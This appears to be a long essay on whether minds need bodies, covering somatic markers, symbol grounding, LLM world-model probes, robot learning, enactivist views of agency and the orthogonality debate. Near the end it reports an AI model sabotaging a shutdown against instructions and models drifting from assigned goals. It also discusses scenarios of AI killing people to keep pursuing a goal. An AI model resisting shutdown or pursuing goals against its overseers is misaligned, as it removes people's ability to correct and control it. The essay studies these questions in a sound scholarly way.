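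*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes Damasio's account of how bodily reactions guide decisions. When a person considers an option, the body reacts as it did to similar options in the past, for example with a faster heartbeat. The brain registers this reaction as a good or bad feeling. Bad options drop out early, so the person has to think carefully about only a few. If this is right, the body partly solves the relevance problem.

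Most of the evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks that look the same. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Win $250 |
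| D | $50 | One of $250 | Win $250 |

In the first study, in 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with the brain damage continued to prefer A and B. In a second study, which measured sweating, twelve healthy players began to sweat more before they chose from a risky deck, but seven patients did not. In a third study, ten healthy players began to sweat and to favour the good decks before they could explain what was going on. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

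Dunn and colleagues discuss several reasons to doubt Damasio's interpretation. When other researchers asked healthy players more detailed questions, almost everyone who chose well could already say roughly which decks were better, so the sweating might result from this knowledge. It might also be a response to high stakes, because players sweated more before choosing the good decks when those decks had the larger wins and losses. In a study of 96 students, the middle third learned to choose well with no difference in sweating between good and bad decks.

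A more direct test is to study people who lack the bodily reactions. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating stop working. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, found that these patients were unimpaired on the gambling task, at recognising facial expressions and at understanding other people's thoughts. They did worse than healthy people only on a test of attributing emotions. According to Dunn and colleagues, the study's six patients did significantly better than the controls on the gambling task. In another study, people with spinal injuries at the neck did as well as controls.

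Damasio's hypothesis can accommodate these results because it allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain predicts the body's reaction without waiting for it. The patients became ill in middle age, so their brains could already have learned what to predict. But Dunn and colleagues point out that another study of patients with the disease found shrinkage in brain areas the as-if loop is supposed to use. They also object that defenders of the hypothesis can explain away almost any negative result by appealing to this loop or to some other bodily signal the patients still had.

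*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming". As the paper describes Damasio's account, the brain evaluates what is good or bad before the body responds, so it is hard to see why the signal has to travel through the body before the brain can use it.

The as-if loop weakens the case for a body even if Damasio is right about it. If the brain can predict the body's reaction, a decision requires a fast estimate of how good or bad each option is, rather than the reaction itself. AlphaGo Zero makes such estimates for positions in Go. The patients who understood the game and still chose badly suggest that people need some such signal as well as knowledge of the facts. Whether anything could matter to an agent that had never had feelings is a separate question about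 where goals come from.

### What these cases can't rule out

Held and Hein's kitten experiment is the best evidence here that a body can be essential to learning. In the ten pairs they tested, the passive kittens, which had ridden in the trolley, also failed to blink at an approaching object, while the active kittens did blink. This counts against the idea that passively associating one sensation with another is enough to develop these skills.

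The passive kittens caught up after two days of moving freely in the light. Because they caught up by moving themselves, their recovery doesn't weaken the conclusion that kittens need such movement. That need makes I.W.'s recovery weaker evidence than it first seems, because he learned to control his body by sight as an adult, after 19 years in which sight, touch and movement had worked together.

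Each person in these studies relied on abilities that others in the studies lacked. I.W. used sight in place of touch, and blind people can learn about shapes through touch, so these cases don't show that someone could do without both. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, comes closer to a case of combined loss, but she learned language through her hands.

Everyone in these studies also inherited a brain that evolved to control a body, and some of its representation of the body may be present from birth. Reilly and Sirigu (2011) note in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* that some people feel phantom limbs they never had, which led researchers to suggest that the brain's map of the body is innate. But most people born without a limb have no such sensations, and none of Vannuscorps and Caramazza's eight participants did.

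Finally, everyone in these studies learned from people with ordinary bodies. The blind participants knew about the colours of fairy-tale books because sighted people talk about books, children and colours. The studies therefore show that a person can do many things without arms, sight, bodily feedback or working limbs, but not that a mind could work if neither it nor its ancestors or teachers had ever had a body. A language model also learns from people with bodies, through what they write, but it lacks the inherited brain and the remaining senses that helped the people in these studies to compensate.

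## Can a system trained on text and images know enough about the physical world?

What people write contains a great deal of information about the world, but to use it, a system must either connect the words to the things they describe or manage without doing so. Making that connection is the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad illustrated with his Chinese dictionary. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes Harnad's question from the one Searle raised with his Chinese room. Searle asked whether a program understands anything, while Harnad asked whether its symbols mean anything in themselves or only to the people who interpret them. Harnad had in mind programs that follow hand-written rules, and he thought that combining them with neural networks might solve the problem. Language models are neural networks that represent words as long lists of numbers,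 and the same question arises for those numbers.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a program can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they reason that text contains only the expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the castaways. It gets through the small talk, but when the other castaway describes a catapult for coconuts and asks how to improve it, the octopus can only offer vague praise. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say.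 Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its reply, "You're not going to get away with this!", was no help either.

The story supports two claims, that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means and that this ignorance will eventually lead it to give bad answers. Only the second matters for effective action, and it has not held up well for language models. Current models give sensible advice about bears because they learned from what thousands of people wrote about them, while the octopus had only two castaways' small talk. The advice would be just as useful to the woman on the island even if the model were only repeating what other people wrote.

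Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings of symbols. Most leading models now learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers as well. A model trained on captioned photographs can pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which the octopus could not do.

### Can a model borrow its connection to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model can get its connection to the world from the people who wrote its training data. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the term from others, who had learned it from others in turn. A language model can refer to it in the same way, by learning the term from what people have written.

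According to the theories of representation they rely on, a model's internal states need the right causes and the right history, as well as a structure that mirrors the world's, such as placing "red" closer to "orange" than to "green". They don't think mirroring is enough, because such correspondences are too easy to find between unrelated things. The causes come through human testimony. Further training can contribute to the history, because if people reward a model for accurate answers, its internal states acquire the function of tracking facts.

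To separate reference from bodily experience, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from complete recordings of what people see, hear, feel and do. It would know far more than a language model about how the world responds to people's actions, but it would still be learning to predict the next item in a recording that somebody else had made. They conclude that a system could have either reference or bodily experience without the other.

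Critics have raised two objections to this position. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the point of showing that a model's words refer to things if this is not meant as evidence that the model understands those words. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that the model circumvents the grounding problem rather than solving it, because it uses text that people have already connected to the world through perception, action and giving reasons. They distinguish learning that people say Paris is the capital of France, which the model does, from learning that Paris is the capital.

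They express this in set theory. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of statements that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set that a person would read in the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything in the answer is something the well-informed person could also have concluded. Anything else is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues think that hallucinations are inevitable, because the model can't check a plausible sentence against the world.

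Judging a model by whether its claims could be concluded from reliable sources is useful for a reference tool but a poor way to judge an agent, because an agent's success depends on whether its predictions are true. By this standard, a model that repeats a mistake shared by all the reliable sources counts as sound, while a model that correctly predicts something nobody could have concluded from existing sources counts as hallucinating.

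Floridi and colleagues extend their argument to models that learn from images, and even to robots, arguing that pixels and sensor readings are only representations of the world. But the signals in a person's optic nerve aren't the world either. Floridi and colleagues reply that human perception is a richer kind of experience, which makes the disagreement about consciousness again. They also accept that philosophers still dispute whether a much closer coupling of sensors and movement could count as grounding.

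For action, it makes little difference whether a model learns about the world directly or from records made by others. A captain can navigate as safely with a chart made by other sailors as with one from the captain's own survey, but the chart will be wrong where a sandbank has since moved and incomplete where nobody measured the depth. An agent that succeeds at many long tasks must contain the information needed to predict what its actions will do, but that information could come from any source. The practical questions are therefore what information models have learned, whether they use it, and what the records leave out.

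### Maps inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models. They gave a model the names of 39,585 places and recorded its internal activity for each one, a list of 8,192 numbers in the largest model. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates latitude and longitude by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results, and tested it on places they had left out of the fitting.

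R², the measure of accuracy, is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. A similar probe estimated when historical figures died, with an R² of 0.84.

A probe could score well even if the model contains no map and stores only which country each place is in, because the probe itself could learn where the countries are. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates, which is weak evidence of a real map. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals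 from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds information about time and place even in the summary vectors that some models output, without looking inside the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark also warned that information can be present in a model without affecting its behaviour. Later experiments have therefore changed models' internal states to see whether their answers change too. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a three-dimensional code for the positions of objects in a described scene. Shifting the code in a chosen direction changed the model's answers about where the objects were, and for the relation "above" this worked in all 100 attempts.

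Other results are less encouraging. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes could recover spatial information from models with an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40 on two kinds of task. The information was fragile, differed between tasks and had little influence on the models' decisions.

What a model learns also depends on what it is trained to do. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small models on routes through grids. The model that learned to predict random walks computed coordinates, and by its middle layers it no longer needed the list of past turns. The models that learned to produce shortest paths kept relying on that list. An agent that has learned only efficient routes might therefore navigate poorly when a road closes.

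The most detailed experiment concerns relations between people and things rather than geography. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tests 11 open models on short descriptions, such as "Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol." Most of the larger models could infer unstated relations, such as that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when the names were random strings of letters.

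To find out how the models stored this, Qin and colleagues used a second description, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They replaced the internal state for "Beth" in the first family with the state for the first mention of "Eve". If that state had labelled Eve as Daisy's daughter, the model should still have named Daisy as her mother. Instead, the model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had stored the role in the family separately from the name, so a new name could take over the role.

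Qin and colleagues also found that the models mostly stored separate links, such as Alice to Beth and Beth to Carol, and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everyone in a single map. The researchers could implant false memories by altering the stored links, which changed the models' answers in predictable ways.

Language models therefore contain some information about how things are arranged, and at least sometimes use it to answer questions. This information is patchier than a complete inner map would be. None of these tests involves weight, friction or anything else an agent would need to know to handle an object.

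### Rating the smell of a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words to test whether the models capture the bodily side of concepts. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. The questions included how exciting the word "flower" is, and how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

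Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. For each model and each dimension, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no good evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of dimension | Dimensions | Comparisons matched, all four models | Dimensions matched by GPT-4 |
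|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement | Pleasantness, feeling of control, excitement, size, gender, concreteness, ease of imagining | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | Touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste, sensations inside the body | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | Foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, torso, rest of the head | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the matches in the last two rows came from GPT-4. It improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions that people's ratings tie closely to sight, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of this tie accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvement, and for about 26% when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with PaLM. This fits the idea that learning from images helps, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Gemini had learned from images too, but it didn't match people on any sensory or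 motor dimension.

Xu and colleagues conclude that considerable sensory and motor experience seems essential to human-like concepts. However, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, closed much of the gap between a model and people without giving the model any such experience. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. On an evaluation set, the correlation between how the model and people grouped words rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

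Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match on movements also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, so the format of the training mattered as well as its content. Wu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the model reorganised what it had learned from text.

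The new information still came from people with bodies, much as blind people learn about colour from sighted people. Neither study tests whether a system can do anything with a flower. A model could accurately predict how strongly people associate scissors with their hands and still be unable to cut paper. Nor does cutting paper require the ability to rate words, since a factory robot could do it without that ability. The ratings are good evidence about how human-like a model's concepts are, but only indirect evidence about whether it could act.

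### What watching can teach

Psychologists study what babies expect of objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring how long they stare. Researchers can test a video model similarly by showing it two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible, and measuring which departs further from the model's predictions.

In February 2025, researchers at Meta reported that a model called V-JEPA passed this test on 98% of the pairs in a benchmark called IntPhys. V-JEPA had learned by predicting a summary of the hidden parts of ordinary videos. Models that predicted pixels instead did much worse. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video did better than chance. At least the simplest part of physical intuition, that objects continue to exist and don't pass through each other, therefore seems learnable from a modest amount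 of video, although Ma and Narayanan suspected that bodily experience might be the only tractable way to learn physical intuition.

Models still fell far short of people on harder tests. IntPhys 2, which Meta released in June 2025, uses more complex scenes. Most of the models first tested on it scored around 50%, no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect. On PhysBench, which has about 10,000 questions on pictures and videos, people scored about 96% and GPT-4o about 49%. Models have since improved quickly on many other benchmarks, so these scores don't establish a limit on what models can learn from video.

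The people's lifelong experience of handling objects may explain part of the gap. But they also had years of continuous sight and brains shaped by evolution, and the benchmarks can't separate these causes.

### How a picture becomes a movement

A vision-language-action model, such as OpenVLA or pi-0, controls a robot from camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". It usually works in a loop:

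1. One part of the model turns the camera image into lists of numbers of the kind that the model also uses for words.
2. A network that has already learned from text and images on the web processes the picture and the instruction together.
3. The model produces a command for the robot, such as a small movement of the gripper.
4. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

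Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) generates commands in much the same way as it generates words. Each command specifies how far the gripper should shift and turn in each direction and how far it should open, and each of these numbers can take 256 values. For example, if the gripper could shift up to 5 cm either way in one step, the values would be about 0.4 mm apart. Pi-0 instead generates a short sequence of smooth movements, with up to 50 commands a second.

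The training data for the last step have to include actions. Zhu distinguishes three things that a system can learn to predict from a history h of what has happened so far:

- a policy, P(a | h, g), which gives the action a to take for a goal g;
- a forward model, P(o′ | h, a), which gives the next observation o′ if the agent takes action a;
- an inverse model, P(a | h, o′), which gives the action that led to observation o′.

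A system can learn all three from a recording of a robot, which contains both the observations and the actions. A web video contains only the observations, so a system can learn from it that a jug usually rises after a hand closes on the handle, but the video doesn't record how hard the hand squeezed. An inverse model trained on robot recordings can guess some of the missing actions, though a human hand and a robot's gripper would need different commands to lift the same jug.

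RT-2, a model trained on both web data and robot data, succeeded in 62% of trials involving objects, backgrounds and rooms that were missing from its robot data. RT-1, an earlier model that had learned much less from the web, succeeded in 32%. RT-2's web training helped it recognise unfamiliar objects and instructions. Its developers reported that this training didn't teach the robot new movements, but let it use the movements in its robot data in new ways.

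### Unfamiliar rooms

Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a system from 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then planned the movements of a robot arm in laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, and the arm picked up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. Much of this ability evidently came from watching video, since 62 hours is very little experience of moving an arm.

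The company Physical Intelligence tested a model called pi-0.5 on chores such as clearing dishes in homes it had never been in. The model did better when its training data covered more homes. With data from about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test home. But it failed on unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets. Sometimes the robot's own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. The developers of both systems ran these tests themselves, so the results may overstate how well the systems work. Neither system comes close to the reliability of an ordinary adult.

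In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported on a successor that also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this more than doubled the rate at which it completed tasks and roughly halved its failures. Practice could remove mistakes that remained after it had copied people's demonstrations. Skilled people seldom grip things clumsily, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a clumsy grip.

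### Touch and force

Some failures have a physical explanation. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram cup between two fingers. Each finger presses with force N, and the friction it provides is at most μN, where μ depends on the surfaces. The cup weighs about 4.9 newtons, so it slips unless

2μN ≥ 4.9.

If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each needs about 12.3 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. A camera can't directly measure μ or the weight of an opaque cup, which may be full or empty. A person finds out by starting to lift the cup and feeling it begin to slip.

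Each human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of its palm and fingers. In an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took about four times as long to light a match after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, although she could still see what she was doing. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks cited this work to argue that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because the videos leave out touch. His argument is strongest for tasks such as threading a needle or fastening a button, where a small error in force ruins the attempt and the fingers hide the point of contact. It is weaker for moving boxes. It also supports collecting data on touch, which robots with suitable sensors can do.

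Simulation can replace some of the practice. In 2019, OpenAI trained a neural network to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, using only simulated experience equivalent to about 13,000 years of real time. The simulator kept changing details such as the size of the cube and the friction, so the network had to learn to adapt to different conditions, which helped it control the real hand. With that hand, it completed 60% of moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of the hardest. An ordinary program that needed no practice worked out which faces to turn, the part that people find intellectually demanding. The network only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

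### Which knowledge needs a trial?

Text and images seem to be good sources of physical knowledge that people can put into words or pictures, such as where places are, what tools are for, which materials burn, what a cup looks like, and in what order to repair a pump. Video adds expectations about how things move. So far, robots have needed real or simulated trials to learn which command produces which movement, how hard to grip, and how to recover when contact goes wrong. A person operating a robot by remote control can supply some of this knowledge. Like text and images, the resulting data record someone else's experience, but they also include the actions.

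Some physical facts are also too local to appear in any record, such as how stiff a particular cellar valve is today. An agent has to find that out with a sensor or by trying the valve, just as a plumber does. It therefore needs a causal connection to the valve, including something that can push it, but it doesn't need to have spent a childhood pushing things.

The need for trials counts against the idea that a system could become a competent carpenter by reading. It is less of an obstacle for machines in general, because engineers can copy what one robot has learned to others of the same design, whereas every human apprentice has to learn from the beginning. An agent can also leave difficult manual work to a person who already has the skill, as when the cellar program asks the neighbour to clean the filter or an AI advises someone at a laboratory bench. The agent then needs enough physical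 knowledge to choose the right task and explain it, and the person needs to know whatever the explanation leaves out.

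## Do goals have to come from a living body?

A robot can know how hard to grip a cup without having any reason to pick one up. People get many of their reasons from their own needs, such as thirst, but the cellar program has a goal only because a householder gave it one. An intrinsic goal arises from an agent's own organisation, while a given goal comes from a designer, a trainer or a user. Some biologists and philosophers think that only living things have intrinsic goals, and that a system with only given goals doesn't really act.

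### The enactivist argument

Enactivism is the branch of embodied cognition that traces the mind back to what an organism does to stay alive. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) starts from the way a cell makes its own parts. The cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. To maintain those conditions, the cell needs a membrane that controls what goes in and out, and it builds this membrane from the proteins and fats. Each step depends on the others, and the cell dies if it can't get the energy to keep them all going. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis.

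On this view, a bacterium has goals because it has to keep this process going. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer might think, and nobody gave it the goal of staying alive. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, data and measure of success from people, who can delete it and reload it later without making it run any worse. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive", and that AI "agents" only mimic agency. He also concludes that a general AI acting autonomously against people's wishes is extremely unlikely.

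Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a similar view to language models. They use three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** what the system needs in order to continue determines what counts as success or failure for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its own behaviour, and regulates its dealings with its surroundings according to those norms.

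A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. When a nurse treats a patient, the treatment serves the patient's goals but isn't the patient's action, because the patient isn't the source of it. A language model fails the test of individuality because people build and maintain it. It fails the test of normativity because people choose the formula that measures its errors in training, and a bad answer doesn't put its existence at risk. It mostly responds to prompts, although software that lets it write plans for itself and use tools gives it more initiative.

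Barandiaran and Almendros nevertheless call a model's behaviour "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts in which people pursue purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. They also accept that people can give a model goals in ordinary language, and that it can partly check whether the results match them. They say it is still an open empirical question whether such systems can operate as if they were agents, which is the question that matters for effective action.

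They also allow that metabolism isn't the only possible basis for agency. A person's habits can sustain one another and form an identity with its own norms, as when someone struggles over a sentence because she thinks of herself as a philosopher. This helps explain why people have goals that do nothing for their survival, but it also ties goals less closely to living cells. If a network of habits can generate norms, an artificial system might in principle have such a network too, even if today's language models don't.

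### Agency as a matter of function

Functionalists define mental states by what they do rather than by what they are made of. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models easily count as agents on this kind of view. For example, a model can infer from a weather forecast that someone going out should take an umbrella, and tell them so.

Daniel Dennett's version relies on prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would achieve those goals if the beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will capture an undefended queen. Dennett took the reliable success of such predictions as evidence that a system has a goal. This standard is easy to meet, and he was willing to apply it even to a thermostat.

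In a 2024 article, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Those that also use a model of their environment to look ahead can, in his view, act for reasons. The evidence that a system has a goal is therefore that it has learned from the outcomes of its behaviour. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero has a goal because it learned from its wins and losses, but the cellar program doesn't have one if a programmer wrote its rule.

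In an article from the same year, Leonard Dung, another philosopher, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. On this account, AlphaGo Zero would score well for planning but poorly for influence, since it can only place stones on a board. Evidence that a system has a goal would cover only one of these dimensions, and wouldn't show how much the system could do to achieve it.

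These philosophers disagree with the enactivists about what agency is, but the argument about action doesn't depend on who is right. Even if agency requires a living body, it doesn't follow that a system without agency in this sense will fail to achieve things.

### Can a given goal steer as firmly as an inborn one?

In games, at least, a program without a living body can act effectively on a goal supplied from outside. Engineers set AlphaGo Zero's goal as a number, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If they had swapped the signs, the same training would have produced a program that was expert at losing. The goal shaped all of AlphaGo Zero's play, and the program became stronger than any human player.

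Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people at chess, Go, complicated scheduling and long proofs, but says these are well-defined problems. He lists seven features of general intelligence and thinks algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows. But Barandiaran and Almendros, who share his view of agency, point out that language models can follow ordinary-language commands, whose meaning depends heavily on context. A system can therefore cope with at least some ambiguity without being alive.

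A goal can guide behaviour even if it originally came from something else. Evolution, for example, gave bacteria their preference for sugar. An enactivist can reply that a bacterium now sustains this preference by its own activity, whereas a program's goals still depend on people. That difference is real, but it matters little for control, because once training is over, a model's weights steer its behaviour whether or not the trainer is still there.

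### Persistence without a stake

The enactivist's best reply is that organisms persist because they have something at stake. A hungry animal that fails to find food in one place looks somewhere else. A system with nothing at stake might drift away from its goal, fail to correct its mistakes, or stop when its instructions run out. This would matter most in long, open-ended tasks.

Barandiaran and Almendros warn that a system might plan and carry out a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are bad at this kind of repair, because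 they can often identify their errors when someone asks but don't notice them otherwise.

In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language models a goal in a simulated trading job and then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the models drifted from their goals to some extent, and they drifted more as the text grew and they became more likely to continue patterns in it.

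The company Andon Labs tested persistence that year by having models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. The best model made more money on average than the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. In one run, a model decided that the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee it was still being charged to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the model's memory filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

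The models in both experiments are well over a year old, so the results are better evidence of how drift happens than of how much current models drift. The results support the enactivists' prediction that systems with nothing at stake will be unreliable over long periods, but they don't necessarily support the enactivists' explanation. If drift comes from copying patterns in the text, better training or regular reminders of the goal might reduce it even if the model still has nothing at stake.

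Being alive doesn't reliably keep an agent working toward a given goal either. A bacterium's needs drive it to look for sugar, but they wouldn't make it work on somebody's cellar. A night watchman has far more at stake than the cellar program, but his body's need for sleep can stop him from keeping watch.

A goal assigned by someone else can also give a system a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead" (quoted in Müller and Cannon). In May 2025, Palisade Research had models solve maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 out of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and in 79 out of 100 without that instruction. One plausible explanation is that its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. The model had no metabolism to protect,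 and its behaviour doesn't show that it feared anything.

An agent with a broad goal can set new, smaller goals for itself. To keep a cellar dry, for example, it might decide to find a better supplier or save for a new pump. But it may have no reason to drop the broad goal when that goal no longer makes sense. If the owner filled the cellar with concrete, a person would stop worrying about the pump, but a badly designed program might keep ordering parts. This flaw would make the program less useful, but it could still do harm.

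### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

People do sometimes give up a goal because they decide it wasn't worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this ability causes trouble for a standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
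2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For instance, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who may see that it is better to lose the battle.

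Müller and Cannon then imagine a superintelligent Go program. In the usual stories about AI risk, the program works out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To reach these conclusions, it has to reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why that reasoning should stop before the program realises that stabbing people hurts them or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

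They consider two ways to rescue the argument. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. The other is to assume that a machine might recognise what is right but have no motivation to do it. They think both assumptions need a defence that the standard argument doesn't provide.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely than a stupid one to believe it. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, and if "utility" means games won, it will conclude that it does not.

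Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its current goal is the only standard it has for comparing the two, so it chooses whichever would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always its current goal. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine unless it changes its goal, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine then changes its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

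He concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but admits that his argument is slightly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

Häggström's reply seems right for a machine with a single, explicit goal, but it applies less clearly to language models, whose behaviour comes from a mix of learned tendencies. Reflection might change which of these tendencies prevail, and researchers can only find out how by testing. Häggström mentions a possibility, suggested by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, that an AI's goals might tend to settle into one of a limited number of stable forms.

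Two reassuring views of AI are also in tension here. Müller and Cannon suggest that a machine with general intelligence could reconsider a terrible goal, while Jaeger holds that no algorithm can set its own goals. If Jaeger is right, nobody can count on the machine to reconsider. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable machines with purely instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people design or use them badly.

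### Heylighen on the evolution of values

In the August 2026 paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen uses the enactivist account to argue against the idea that AI threatens human survival. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to organisms' need to maintain themselves. Natural selection kills animals that eat poisonous berries, but an animal that spits out bitter ones avoids the danger because its sense of taste selects against the berries first. Heylighen calls such a mechanism a "vicarious selector", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Over billions of years, evolution has built a vast hierarchy of these mechanisms, from cell membranes to fear and social norms.

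Heylighen argues that language models have acquired preferences rather than inherent values, which they learn from what people write and from people's ratings of their answers. Animals evolved a drive for dominance because they competed for resources, but developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive and inclined to flatter. If the power to a data centre failed, the AI would stop without trying to restore it. He therefore dismisses scenarios in which AI systems try to enslave or exterminate people.

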